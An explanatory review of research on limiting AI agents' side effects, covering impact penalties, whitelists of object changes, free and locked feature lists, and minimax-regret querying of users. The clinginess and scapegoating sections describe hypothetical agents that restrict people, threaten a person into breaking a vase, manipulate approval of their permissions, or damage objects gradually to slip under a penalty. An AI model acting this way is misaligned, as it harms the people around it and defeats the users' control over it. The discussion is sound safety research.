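# Restricting which environment changes are permitted, to limit an AI agent's side effects

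## What side effects are, and whose changes can be restricted

An AI agent that carries out a task can also change things its task description never mentioned. Researchers call these changes negative side effects, or side effects for short, when people would rather the agent had not made them. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) works through the standard example in detail. A robot has to push a box from one place in a room to another as quickly as possible. Its makers gave it an accurate model of how the box moves and how long each push takes, but they overlooked the rug. The shortest route crosses the rug, so the robot pushes the box over it and leaves the rug dirty. The robot has not malfunctioned, because crossing the rug is the best available plan according to its model.

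*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gave the problem of side effects its usual form, with the example of a robot that moves a box and has a vase of water in its path. An engineer can subtract reward for knocking over the vase, but the robot could also short out sockets or damage walls, and finding and penalising every such side effect may not be feasible. A reward that covers one aspect of the room gives everything else a weight of zero, so the agent will accept a large disruption in return for a tiny gain on the task. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) adds that people leave so much out partly because their surroundings already satisfy most of their preferences. For example, people don't include "keep the rug clean" in a box-moving task when the rug is already clean.

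Better goals would not remove every side effect. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020), a survey of the field, mentions self-driving cars in Boston that stopped for seagulls that would not leave the road, because the cars' software avoided obstacles. The passengers did not object to the goal, but the software lacked the information that edging forward startles the birds. Engineers later added it.

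### The box-pushing robot as a decision problem

The robot plans with a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action in each state leads to each possible next state, and a reward for each action in each state. In one simulated version, the room is a grid of 15 by 15 squares. Every action takes one unit of time, and a move succeeds with probability 0.9 and slides to the right with probability 0.1. Three variables, called features, describe a state: the robot's two coordinates and whether it is pushing the box. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and the robot computes the policy with the highest expected reward, which here means the shortest expected time to the goal. No feature represents what covers the floor, so the model assigns the same reward to pushing the box over bare boards as over the rug,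 and the robot has no reason to prefer either.

Saisubramanian and colleagues define a side effect as an undesired effect of an agent's actions that occurs in addition to the intended effects and that the agent's model leaves out. They assume a function $N(\zeta, E)$ that gives the probability of the side effect when the agent follows the trajectory $\zeta$ (a sequence of states and actions) in the environment $E$. A second function assigns a penalty based on how much the user minds the side effect. Because the first function depends on the environment and the second on the user, the agent's designers can hardly specify either before deployment.

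A side effect is avoidable in an environment if some policy completes the task there without ever producing it, so that $N(\zeta, E) = 0$ for every trajectory the policy can generate. Otherwise it is unavoidable. For example, a robot carrying a box can avoid dirtying a rug in the middle of the room by going around it. If the rug covers the entire floor, no policy can deliver the box without dirtying the rug, even if the robot is taught about rugs. Avoidability depends on the environment, so this unavoidable side effect would no longer occur if the rug were removed.

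Avoidable does not mean cheap. Suppose the direct route takes 20 units of time and the route round the rug takes 26. A user who wants a clean rug then has to accept a loss of 6. The largest loss in task performance that the user will accept for the sake of fewer side effects is the slack, written $\delta$. A policy $\pi$ respects it if

$$V^*(s_0) - V^{\pi}(s_0) \le \delta,$$

where $V^*(s_0)$ is the best expected reward available from the starting state and $V^{\pi}(s_0)$ is what $\pi$ earns. To find the smallest slack that avoids side effects altogether, Saisubramanian and colleagues delete from the model every action that causes one, solve the model again, and take the difference between the two optimal values. If no solution remains, the required slack is infinite and the side effect is unavoidable. In their simulations of box-pushing and driving, the slack for avoidable side effects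 was typically within 15% of the expected cost of the task. Those were small grids, and the figure probably reflects their layout more than it predicts anything about real rooms. Where a clean route would take ten times as long, they suggest, a user may prefer some dirt.

The matching limit on the side-effect penalty is the tolerance, which is the amount of penalty a person is willing to leave in place. If each push across a square of rug has a penalty of 5 and the route crosses three squares, the total is 15, and someone with a tolerance of 20 does nothing about it. In this literature, that person is called the designer, a slightly confusing term for whoever changes the environment, usually the user rather than the robot's maker.

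### Penalising change in general

Perhaps nobody needs to mention rugs at all. The agent could instead lose reward for changing things, whatever they are. An impact measure is a rule that scores how much an agent changes its environment, and Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give the general form in which most proposals use one:

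$$R(s_t) = R_{\text{spec}}(s_t) - \lambda \cdot d(s_t, b_t).$$

Here $R_{\text{spec}}$ is the reward the makers wrote down, $b_t$ is a baseline state, $d$ measures how far the actual state deviates from the baseline, and the weight $\lambda$ sets how much deviation counts against the task. For the box robot, the baseline might be the room as it was at the start, or the room as it would be now if the robot had stood still.

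Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) show in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* that an agent with the starting state as its baseline has an incentive to stop other people from changing anything. In their grid world, it takes a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt before a hungry customer can eat it. If the baseline is instead a world in which the agent never acted, an agent rewarded for saving a vase from the end of the belt collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that step removes both incentives in their tests.

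There are two well-known ways to fill in the deviation $d$. Relative reachability, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues propose, is the average loss in how easily the agent can reach each possible state, compared with the baseline:

$$d_{RR} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(b_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big),$$

where $R(x; s)$ is the reachability of $s$ from $x$. A stain that the robot cannot remove cuts off every state in which the rug is clean, so it costs more than a stain the robot can wash out. Attainable utility preservation, from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaces the states with a set of auxiliary reward functions. It adds up how much an action changes the agent's ability to earn each of them, in either direction, compared with doing nothing. The auxiliary functions need not resemble what the user wants. In small grid worlds, five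 randomly generated ones were enough to produce cautious behaviour.

That last result is impressive and shows the appeal of the approach, since nobody had to write down what counts as a side effect. But a generic $d$ takes only two states as input, with no information about the user. Suppose the same robot works in two identical rooms, and the rug is an heirloom in one, while in the other the owner plans to throw it out tomorrow. Damaging the rug gets the same penalty in both rooms, because the states and baselines are the same. Changing $\lambda$ cannot separate the two cases, because it scales both penalties equally.

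The weight can separate changes that bring a large reward from changes that bring a small one. Krakovna and colleagues compare a robot that would break a vase to save a few steps with one that has to break eggs to make an omelette. A suitable weight makes the penalty larger than the small gain from breaking the vase but smaller than the large gain from making the omelette. This works if the changes people accept are also the ones the task rewards highly, but people can object to a highly rewarded change.

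In an example from Lindner and colleagues, an AI system runs a chemical plant for maximum output and is penalised for the mass of waste it releases. One reaction yields a small amount of toxic waste, while another yields a larger amount of something harmless, such as oxygen. The penalty favours the toxic reaction because it releases less waste. Raising the penalty's weight eventually shuts the plant down, and lowering it brings back the risk of toxic waste. Designers could build the difference between the two kinds of waste into the measure, for instance by choosing auxiliary reward functions that reflect which waste is dangerous. But they would then have to specify what is valuable, which the generic measure was meant to make unnecessary.

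Defenders of generic measures reasonably reply that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so an arbitrary change is more likely to be bad than good, and a penalty on change will be right on average. Shah and colleagues take this further and infer preferences from the state in which the agent finds the environment. Penalizing change seems a sound default when nobody can say what matters, but it would still make a robot take a longer route around a rug its owner doesn't want.

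Even a penalty aimed at a known harm can make agents less helpful. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) describes a test in which agents built on language models could do favours for one another, some of which harmed an absent team. Penalising harmful favours cut the rate of harm among risky favours from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also cut the share of favours that the agents granted from 77.5% to 70.5%, and the requesters' success fell by the same amount.

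### Two lists

If a generic measure cannot supply the user's view of particular changes, someone has to write that view down. One way is to list the changes the agent may make. Zhang, Durfee and Singh, in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, sort the features of a state into three groups. Free features are those the agent knows it may change, such as its own position. Locked features are those it knows it must not change. The rest are unknown: nobody has told the agent about them, and it treats them as locked until somebody does. It then looks for the best policy that never enters a state in which a locked or unknown feature differs from its starting value. For the box robot, the position of the box would be free and the cleanliness of the rug locked or, more likely, unknown. Either way the robot goes round. (A related proposal, whitelisting, which TurnTrout, in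 *Worrying about the Vase*, sets out, permits certain kinds of change to objects and penalises all others.)

A list of this kind can prevent avoidable side effects, provided that the agent's features describe them. Zhang and colleagues assume that the agent has a complete model of its task and environment, and is uncertain only about which features the user minds it changing. A robot with no variable for the rug can't lock it. If the rug covers the floor, locking it leaves no policy that completes the task. In a later paper by Zhang, Durfee and Singh, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, the agent asks about further changes until it finds a safe policy or proves that none exists, in which case it stops. Stopping is right if the rug is an heirloom, but not very useful if the user would accept a little dirt to get the box moved.

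The other list covers changes that people may make around the agent. In *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021) give the designer a finite set of modifications, such as removing the rug, covering it with a protective sheet, or leaving everything as it is. With the sheet in place, the robot can push the box along the same route without dirtying the rug, even if its model omits rugs and the rug reaches every wall. This list can therefore address both avoidable and unavoidable side effects, whether or not the agent's features represent what is being damaged. However, someone must notice the damage, and people must be able and willing to rearrange the environment. The approach would not help a driver whose car splashes pedestrians, for example, because the driver cannot drain the road.

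Whoever writes either list decides which side effects to prevent. Saisubramanian and colleagues state explicitly that, with the second list, the user sets priorities among side effects by controlling which modifications are available. If the list includes a sheet to cover the rug but nothing to protect the vase, the agent could still damage the vase.

### The side effects that most of this work assumes

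The survey by Saisubramanian and colleagues classifies side effects by seven properties, including severity, reversibility and whether they stop the agent from finishing its task. It finds that most methods target effects that are significant but not safety-critical, such as a self-driving car splashing pedestrians. Failing to recognise a construction worker's hand signals is safety-critical, and would give the car's makers good reason to take it off the road and redesign it. Most of the research also assumes that side effects do not interfere with the task. An agent that dirties a rug while delivering a box still delivers the box, which is partly why engineers miss such effects during testing.

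These limits matter most for methods that use slack, because those methods put the task first and reduce side effects only within the loss the user has allowed. That order is sensible for a stained rug but would be indefensible for an injury, and Saisubramanian and colleagues accept that safety-critical effects may call for the reverse. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) cites a scheme with the reverse order, by Bajgar and Horenovsky, in which no other goal may ever overrule a check for human rights violations. Locked features already take priority over the task, since the agent gives up the task rather than change one. They could in principle prevent more serious harms than a dirty rug, but only harms that someone thought to represent in the model.

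## Listing the changes an agent may make

Listing permitted changes requires a way to describe a change, and two proposals from 2018 describe changes differently. Alex Turner, writing online as TurnTrout, describes a change as one kind of object turning into another, such as a vase turning into shards. Zhang and colleagues describe it as a variable in the agent's model taking a new value, such as a carpet going from clean to dirty. The two descriptions differ in which changes they let a user permit, and each leaves out some kinds of damage.

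### A whitelist of object changes

TurnTrout's agent divides its surroundings into objects and keeps a probability distribution over what each one is. For example, it might give an object a 0.5 probability of being a chair, 0.3 a phone and 0.2 a computer. The agent updates these beliefs after each action. If probability has moved from one class to another and the whitelist doesn't contain that transition, a penalty proportional to the amount that moved is subtracted from the task's reward.

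Suppose a vase stands on a robot's direct route to its goal. The robot gives the object a probability of 0.8 of being a vase, 0.1 of being shards and 0.1 of being a lamp. If it drives straight through, those probabilities become 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, so 0.7 moves from "vase" to "shards". The direct route takes 4 steps and the detour takes 6. The robot minimizes the number of steps plus a penalty, which is the probability moved multiplied by a weight. With a weight of 10, the direct route totals 4 + 7 = 11, so the robot takes the detour. With a weight of 2, it totals 4 + 1.4 = 5.4, which is less than 6, so the robot breaks the vase. In this example, the whitelist protects the vase only if the weight is above about 2.9.

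Each whitelist entry permits a change in one direction only. A user can permit "shards to vase" without permitting "vase to shards", so the robot can mend vases without penalty but is still penalized for breaking them. A measure based only on the distance between two states would penalize mending and breaking equally.

TurnTrout proposes building the list by showing the agent videos of acceptable behaviour and adding every object change in them. This takes less work than writing the transitions down by hand, but if someone in a video happens to drop a cup, the agent would presumably be permitted to do that too.

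A second version drops the named classes. A trained network represents each object as a point $z$ in a space where similar objects should lie close together, and the whitelist stores the start and end points of the changes seen in training. The agent then scores an observed change from $z_1$ to $z_2$ by its distance from the nearest permitted change:

$$\text{Dissimilarity}(z_1, z_2) = \min_{(z_{\text{start}},\, z_{\text{end}}) \in \text{whitelist}} \big[ d(z_1, z_{\text{start}}) + d(z_2, z_{\text{end}}) \big],$$

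where $d$ is ordinary straight-line distance. Say the list contains one change, a closed door at (0, 0) becoming an open door at (1, 0). A slightly different door that goes from (0, 0.2) to (1, 0.3) scores 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. A vase that goes from (4, 0) to shards at (4, 3) scores about 4 + 4.2 = 8.2. The formula has an awkward feature, which is that it ignores how far the object itself moved. If the vase's point shifts by a hair, the change still scores about 7, because both ends are far from any door. A working version would probably have to scale the score by the size of the shift.

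TurnTrout tested the version with named classes in 100 randomly generated grid worlds of at most 5 by 5 squares. The agents earned reward for reaching a goal square quickly, with no explicit penalty for breaking objects. One agent used ordinary Q-learning, which estimates by trial and error how much reward each action will eventually bring, and the other used Q-learning with the whitelist penalty. To imitate imperfect vision, the simulation drew the agent's confidence in each object's true class from a normal distribution with mean 0.8 and a standard deviation between 0 and 0.175.

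The ordinary agent reached every goal but broke more than 80 objects, while the whitelist agent broke almost none. The whitelist agent also reached every goal at moderate noise, and its failures rose to at most 10 of 100 levels as the noise grew. So the penalty works when the simulation supplies the right object classes. However, these worlds were tiny, and the test did not cover how the agent treats changes that other people make.

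Turner has since added a warning to the post, which treats a reward function as a statement of the agent's goals. Turner now considers this a misconception, because reward in training acts more like a setting for how strongly each experience changes the network. An agent that computes its plan from the penalised reward will go round the vase whenever that plan scores higher, but a neural network trained with the same penalty may have learned to avoid vases in general, or only the ones it met in training.

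### Free, locked and unknown features

Zhang and colleagues give the example of a housekeeping robot whose user wants clean floors and doesn't think to mention that an open door lets the cat escape. Their agent changes only the features of its environment that it knows it is allowed to change, however much reward another change would bring.

In their example, an agent starts in the bottom left corner of a building with three doors, three boxes, a carpet and a switch. Door 1 is open, doors 2 and 3 are closed, the carpet is clean, and the user wants the switch turned off as quickly as is safe. The fastest route crosses the carpet and dirties it. The agent could instead go through door 1, push box 1 or box 2 out of the way, and open door 2. It could also walk around all the boxes and open door 2, which takes longer still. The request implies that the agent may change its own location and the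 switch. The agent doesn't know whether the boxes contain anything fragile, or whether the user minds a dirty carpet or an open door.

With everything else unknown, the agent may not take any of these routes. If the user frees door 2, the agent can take the long way around the boxes. If the user also frees box 1, the agent can take the quicker way past it. Freeing box 1 alone gains nothing, because the quicker route also requires door 2. The value of one entry on the list can therefore depend on the others.

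Zhang and colleagues call the best policy that respects the list safely-optimal, and they find it with a linear program, a standard method for maximising a weighted sum under linear constraints. The unknowns are occupancy measures. The occupancy $x(s,a)$ is the expected number of times the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step. The program is

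$$\max_{x \ge 0} \; \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\, r(s,a)$$

subject to

$$\sum_{a'} x(s',a') = \gamma \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\, T(s' \mid s,a) + \mathbf{1}[s' = s_0] \quad \text{for every state } s',$$

$$x(s,a) = 0 \quad \text{for every } s \in S_{\Phi_L \cup \Phi_?} \text{ and every } a.$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $T$ gives the transition probabilities and $s_0$ is the starting state. Under the first constraint, the agent can occupy a state only as often as it arrives there, plus once for the state in which it starts. The second constraint applies the list by forbidding the agent from ever visiting a state in $S_{\Phi_L \cup \Phi_?}$, the set of states in which at least one locked feature (in $\Phi_L$) or unknown feature (in $\Phi_?$) differs from its starting value.

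The second constraint applies only to states, but together with the first it also rules out the actions that lead to forbidden states. In a simple example, the agent's first move is either "across" the carpet or "round" it, and $\gamma = 0.9$. The occupancies of these two actions at the start must add up to 1. Going across dirties the carpet, and the resulting state has 0.9 times the occupancy of "across". Since that state must have an occupancy of 0, "across" must as well, so "round" has an occupancy of 1. To turn the solution into a policy, the agent divides the occupancy of each action in a state by the total for that state.

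Requiring exactly zero visits can rule out every policy when actions can misfire. Suppose that "round" slips onto the carpet with probability 0.1. The dirty state then gets an occupancy of 0.09 from "round" too, so the constraint forbids both moves and the program has no solution. The survey by Saisubramanian and colleagues accordingly classifies the method as one for deterministic side effects. In their later paper, Zhang and colleagues suggest replacing the zero with an upper limit on visits to unsafe states when outcomes are random. But a dirty carpet stays dirty, so every state after the slip counts as unsafe. The limit would therefore restrict the discounted time during which the carpet is dirty, and a stain in the last few steps would add little to that total.

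If the robot could also wait, it could satisfy the zero constraint by never moving. Zhang and colleagues therefore also require the total occupancy of the goal states to reach a minimum, which they set at 0.1 in their experiments. When no policy meets both requirements, the program has no solution, and the agent learns that it cannot do the task safely with its current permissions.

Another difficulty is the number of states. One test grid used by Zhang and colleagues has 36 squares, ten carpets that are each clean or dirty, and a two-position switch, which makes 36 × 2¹⁰ × 2 = 73,728 states. Each additional carpet doubles the number. For larger problems, Zhang and colleagues mention deleting unsafe actions in advance, attaching a heavy penalty to unsafe states, or solving the program approximately. Approximate methods may lose the guarantee of safety, optimality, or both.

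### What a user can put on each list

TurnTrout's list can easily allow a change in one direction only, but the basic version of the linear-program approach cannot. It compares each feature with its starting value, so if the carpet's state is locked and the carpet starts dirty, the agent may not clean it. The agent also may not open a door whose state is locked, walk through and shut it again, because the states in between are forbidden.

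Zhang and colleagues suggest some refinements. A revertible feature is one that the agent may change during the task if it restores the starting value by the end. For door 2, the agent needs one extra step to close it. A user could also limit a feature to a range, such as letting the agent move a box only a short distance. Permission can also depend on other features. For example, interior doors may stay open as long as exterior doors stay closed. The linear program can handle all of these refinements because the user can redefine which states are forbidden. For the rule about interior and exterior doors, the forbidden states would be those in which an interior door and an exterior door are both open.

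TurnTrout's list cannot easily limit how far the agent moves an object. A box that has moved across the room is still a box, so no probability shifts from one class to another and the agent receives no penalty. A reader of TurnTrout's post pointed out that even people sometimes drop things where nobody can get them back. TurnTrout had not considered this, and thought that the agent's main goal might have to account for it. It is also difficult to allow a change only under certain conditions, since the list permits each transition wherever it occurs.

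Finer permissions make planning harder. Zhang and colleagues note that, in the worst case, the number of combinations to consider when deciding what to ask the user is as large as the number of states. They propose using simpler, more cautious permissions, for instance by treating a door as revertible even if the user would sometimes let it stay open. This makes the agent somewhat less efficient but adds no new risks.

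When another reader asked how the two proposals compared, TurnTrout argued that whitelisting copes with random outcomes, needs no complete model, and lets the agent accept an unlisted change when the reward is large enough. He also asked how an agent outside a toy model would decide whether a door was open if it was unlocked but shut, or slightly ajar. That seems a fair criticism of the feature list, but named object classes also have unclear boundaries. Whether reward should be able to outweigh the list depends on what the list protects. A penalty is more useful than a ban for a scuffed wall, but the user wants a ban for an heirloom vase, since a weight of 2 was enough to get the vase in the earlier example broken.

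### When the list is incomplete

No list will contain every change that a useful plan requires. TurnTrout accepts this and argues that an incomplete whitelist makes the agent miss opportunities but doesn't make its behaviour unsafe. Penalising unlisted changes by default also catches tricks nobody foresaw. If an agent has to find the shortest path of blue tiles and has a can of blue paint, it could paint red tiles blue. It would be penalised for this even if nobody had thought of the trick, because "red tile to blue tile" is not on the list.

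The same default also penalises harmless painting. With five colours of tile there are 20 directed transitions, and demonstrations are unlikely to include them all. An agent could generalise from the ones it has seen, but one of Turner's readers asked how such an agent, when controlling traffic signals, would avoid treating "red light to green light" as permission for "green light to red light". Turner conceded the point and said it was unclear how big the problem was. The version with points in a space would still penalise painting tiles in unfamiliar colours, though less than a wholly new kind of change.

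The other remedy is to let the agent propose additions to the list. Zhang, Durfee and Singh develop this idea into a method for choosing which questions to ask. TurnTrout adds that the agent should be indifferent to whether a person approves its proposal, since otherwise it would have a reason to manipulate that person.

TurnTrout's claim about safety holds only for changes that the object classes can describe. TurnTrout gives the example of passing a strong magnet over a hard drive, which destroys the data but leaves the object a hard drive, and has no solution for it. The agent isn't penalized for damage that the classes can't describe, whereas leaving a transition off the list makes the agent too cautious.

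An agent's beliefs can also change when the world does not. Suppose that the robot thinks an object in a dark corner is equally likely to be a vase or a jug, then turns on its lamp and becomes nearly certain that it is a jug. Almost half the probability has moved from vase to jug, although the object is the same. A reader of Turner's post objected that penalizing changes in belief gives the agent a reason to learn as little as possible. Turner had noticed this too, and saw it as part of the broader problem of getting agents to want accurate information at all.

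### Clinginess

A robot whose whitelist omits "vase to shards" is penalised when a vase breaks. If it is also penalised when a visitor breaks the vase, it has a reason to keep visitors away from vases. TurnTrout calls an agent clingy when it prevents other people, as well as itself, from having certain effects, and states that agents with whitelists are clingy. Amodei and colleagues had already warned that an agent penalised for changes to its environment would resist natural changes and the actions of other agents. At the extreme, the easiest way to prevent unlisted changes might be to put every relevant object into protective storage before starting the task.

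One of Turner's readers considered this the most damning flaw, because adding a safeguard to an AI that already does what people want should not make it worse. This safeguard could make an agent that cures disease worse. Even if "sick to healthy" is on the list, people who recover will go on to break things, and those breakages are not on it. Turner guessed that a clingy agent would cure cancer patients and then put them in stasis.

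The obvious fix is to penalize the agent only for changes that would not have happened if it had done nothing. TurnTrout describes a version with quotas, which penalizes a transition only when it occurs more times than it would have without the agent. This works for a vase that was going to fall anyway, but not for people's responses to the agent, which would not have occurred if it had stayed idle. If those responses are penalized, the agent still has a reason to prevent them.

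In *Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures*, a follow-up from the same month, TurnTrout tries to separate the agent's own effects from other people's. The first attempt compares what happens with an imagined case in which the agent does nothing but the person behaves as if they had seen it carry out its plan. This fails when the agent pushes a vase to the left and the person then decides to break it. In the imagined case the vase never moved, so the person couldn't reach it, and the agent is penalized for the person's decision. At each turn, the final proposal finds the effects that follow only if the agent takes that turn's action, and penalizes those that also appear, at the same time step, in the final outcome. Because of the last condition, an agent isn't penalized for knocking a vase off a table if it catches the vase before it breaks.

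All this assumes an agent that can predict people and consequences perfectly. Even then, Turner concludes, the fix creates a new problem, because an agent that is no longer penalized for what people do can avoid a penalty by getting a person to break the vase, for instance by threatening them. Turner later called this scapegoating. Penalizing the agent for everything would remove this incentive to use people, but would give it a reason to restrict them. To avoid both problems, someone would have to specify which kinds of influence over people are acceptable, and Turner doubted that a formula could do this without value judgements.

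In the feature-list approach, Zhang and colleagues assume that only the robot changes feature values. Without this assumption, their agent would be clingy too, because the linear program forbids states regardless of who caused them. If someone might open door 2 while the agent is working, the agent would have to find a policy that stops them or conclude that it had no safe policy. A user could mark as free every feature that other people are likely to change, but then the agent could change those features too.

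### Slow changes and shifting categories

Sensors are noisy, so a robot penalized for every small change in its beliefs could hardly move. TurnTrout's agent therefore reduces the penalty according to how likely it is that a shift was only noise. But this could let the agent avoid the penalty by acting gradually. Breaking a vase in one blow shifts 0.7 of probability at once, while wearing it away over 14 steps shifts 0.05 at a time, and each small shift could pass as noise. TurnTrout replies that the problem doesn't arise without noise, and that an advanced agent would presumably manage its beliefs well. This isn't very reassuring, because a capable agent can still have a dirty camera. Comparing beliefs over longer periods would catch gradual damage, but it would also give other people more time to change things.

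The list also depends on how the agent divides the world into objects. Turner assumes that the agent divides it into discrete objects at a single level, so it need not identify a forest, a tree and the tree's bark all at once. If the whitelist omits "floor to tiles", the agent is penalized for breaking up a tiled floor. But if the agent comes to represent the floor as a collection of tiles, removing one no longer counts as a change from floor to tiles, and the whitelist stops protecting the floor even though no one has edited the list. Turner thought it would be difficult to prove that a whitelist keeps its meaning through such a change in the agent's categories, even with a correct translation from the old ones to the new. Locked features would have the same problem if the agent replaced its variables, though Zhang and colleagues assume a fixed set that the user understands.

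Choosing the categories involves a judgement about what matters. On the podcast AXRP (2021), the interviewer Daniel Filan compared an action that happens to alter the weather a year later with one that deliberately sends a hurricane into a major city. He asked what separates the two, other than that people care about one of them. Victoria Krakovna, who had worked on relative reachability, answered that an impact measure probably can't be both independent of values and useful.

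### From object changes to the ability to achieve goals

Turner gave up lists within months, arguing as TurnTrout in *Towards a New Impact Measure* (September 2018) that the dilemma over clinginess came from thinking about effects on the world at all. The post defines impact as a change in the ability to achieve goals. This rules out both kinds of list, since impact is no longer about object identities or a list of variables. Painting a few cars pink has little impact because nearly everything else remains possible afterwards, but filling the universe with pink cars has a great deal because nothing is left for any other purpose.

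This became attainable utility preservation, the measure based on auxiliary reward functions. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) uses $n$ auxiliary functions and scores the impact of taking action $a$ in state $s$ as

$$d(s,a) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big| Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing) \big|,$$

where $\varnothing$ means doing nothing, and $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most that the agent could earn under the $i$-th auxiliary function after that action. The agent receives the task reward minus $\lambda \, d(s,a)$. No object classes appear in the formula, so the agent doesn't have to decide whether the floor is one thing or many. The paper reports that a single randomly generated auxiliary reward was enough to avoid side effects in four tasks from SafeLife, a test suite based on Conway's Game of Life. These tasks are far more complicated than a 5-by-5 grid with vases.

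The method still needs a value for the weight $\lambda$. TurnTrout's original version allowed the agent a fixed multiple of the impact of a small reference action, such as making one paperclip. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts the weight while the agent is running, with a formal guarantee on how often violations occur. It also allows other scoring functions in place of the $Q$ values.

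*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) takes a similar approach. Its agent earns extra reward for staying able to do tasks it might be given later, and a baseline policy removes the incentive to interfere with other events. Someone still has to define the possible future tasks, which the paper describes as simpler than defining side effects. Zhang, Durfee and Singh, by contrast, kept the list of features, and their agent asks the user whether it may change the unknown ones.

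## Asking the user about changes not on the list

People rarely label every feature that matters. According to Zhang and colleagues, they lack the time, patience or foresight, or they wrongly assume that the agent already knows things such as how cats behave and what vases are worth. An agent that treats every unlabelled feature as locked is safe, but it may take a needlessly long route or find no route at all. Asking about every unknown feature would be tedious, and many of the answers would not change the agent's plan. Zhang and colleagues therefore look for the few questions whose answers could change what the agent does.

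### Features worth asking about

In the room with three doors, three boxes and a carpet, the agent starts with seven unknown features. Suppose the user locks some of them and frees the rest. The agent can then compute its best safe policy for that case. A policy that is best in at least one such case is a dominating policy. The set of dominating policies is

$$\Gamma = \Big\{ \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi_\Phi} V^\pi \;:\; \Phi \subseteq \Phi_? \Big\},$$

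where $\Phi_?$ is the set of unknown features and $\Pi_\Phi$ contains the policies that change neither the features in $\Phi$ nor any feature the agent already knows to be locked. An unknown feature is relevant if some dominating policy changes it. In this room, no dominating policy moves box 3 or opens door 3, so the agent has no reason to ask about either.

The direct way to find the dominating policies is to solve one linear program for each subset of the unknown features. Seven features have 128 subsets, and each further feature doubles the number. The DomPolicies algorithm avoids most of this work by building the list of relevant features as it goes. It first locks nothing and finds that the fastest route crosses the carpet, so the carpet goes on the list. It then locks the carpet, and the best remaining route moves box 1 and opens door 2, which adds those two features. It continues,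 smallest subsets first, until it has dealt with every subset of the features on the list. In the room, it solves only five linear programs:

| Features treated as locked | Best remaining route | Unknown features the route changes |
|---|---|---|
| None | Across the carpet | Carpet |
| Carpet | Past box 1 | Box 1, door 2 |
| Carpet, box 1 | Past box 2 | Box 2, door 2 |
| Carpet, door 2 | None | None |
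| Carpet, box 1, box 2 | Around all the boxes | Door 2 |

The list ends with four relevant features, which have 16 subsets, so the algorithm has skipped 11. It skips a subset when an earlier result already determines the answer. For example, the route past box 1 is the best one when the carpet is locked. That route doesn't touch box 2, so it is still the best when the carpet and box 2 are both locked. The first row of the table lets the algorithm skip seven subsets in this way, because the route across the carpet is available whenever the carpet isn't locked. The second row lets it skip one. The fourth lets it skip three, since locking more features can't create a route where there was none.

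Zhang and colleagues prove that DomPolicies finds every dominating policy. In the worst case, it still solves a linear program for every subset of the relevant features, or about a trillion programs for 40 relevant features. How much computation it saves depends on how many features are irrelevant and how many subsets it can skip.

### One question about a few features

Four features may still be too many to ask about. Zhang and colleagues consider an agent that already has a safe policy and can interrupt the user once to ask about at most $k$ features. With $k = 2$, it might ask whether it may move box 1 and whether it may move box 2.

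Planning for the worst outcome doesn't help it choose. In the worst case the user has locked everything, and then every question is equally useless. Zhang and colleagues use regret instead, a criterion that Regan and Boutilier had applied to questions about rewards in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012). The regret of a question is the amount the agent loses by not having asked a better one. Let $u(Q, C)$ be the value of the agent's best safe policy after it asks about the features in $Q$, when the features in $C$ are the ones that are really free. The agent may then change only the features in both sets. The maximum regret of $Q$ is

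$$MR(Q) = \max_{Q',\, C} \big[\, u(Q', C) - u(Q, C) \,\big],$$

where $Q'$ is any other question about $k$ relevant features. The agent asks the question with the smallest maximum regret, called the minimax-regret query.

Suppose the room also has a corridor that leads to the switch in 30 steps without changing anything. The carpet route takes 10 steps, the route past box 1 takes 14, the route past box 2 takes 15 and the route around the boxes takes 18. If the agent asks about box 1 and door 2 but only the carpet is free, it has to take the corridor. Asking about the carpet would have let it take the 10-step route, so its regret is 20. If it asks about the carpet and door 2, the worst case is that the carpet is locked while box 1 and door 2 are free. It then walks around the boxes in 18 steps when it could have taken 14, a regret of 4. Every other pair has a maximum regret of at least 16,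 so the agent should ask about the carpet and door 2.

Comparing every question with every other in every possible case would be slow. Zhang and colleagues show that the agent only needs to compare each question with the dominating policies that change at most $k$ features. Their algorithm, MMRQ-k, also ignores features that can't affect the choice. Suppose $k = 2$ and there are many routes, each crossing a different carpet and each slower than the one before. The best question is about the two fastest routes. In its worst case, both are locked and the third is free, so routes slower than the third don't matter.

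A greedy alternative builds the question by repeatedly adding the features that would most reduce the worst-case regret. It can commit too early to the features on the best route. In a small example from the slides by Zhang and colleagues, the greedy choice of two carpets has a worst-case regret of 10, compared with 1 for the best choice. It also makes poor use of finer permissions. When the agent may also ask whether a door is revertible, the greedy method uses both questions on door 2, whereas MMRQ-k selects one about door 2 and one about the carpet, because closing the door takes only one extra step.

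Zhang and colleagues compared the methods in 1,500 simulated trials on a 6 by 6 grid with ten randomly placed carpets. The agent received a random penalty for crossing a bare square and none for crossing a carpet, so it had a reason to prefer the carpets. The left column and top row had no carpets, which guaranteed a safe route. MMRQ-k matched an exhaustive search in every case and took much less time. The greedy method was even faster and often did as well when $k$ was small. When $k$ was close to ten, even random questions did well because there were few different questions to choose from. The gap between MMRQ-k and the other methods was widest when the agent could ask about four of ten relevant carpets, which allows 210 different questions.

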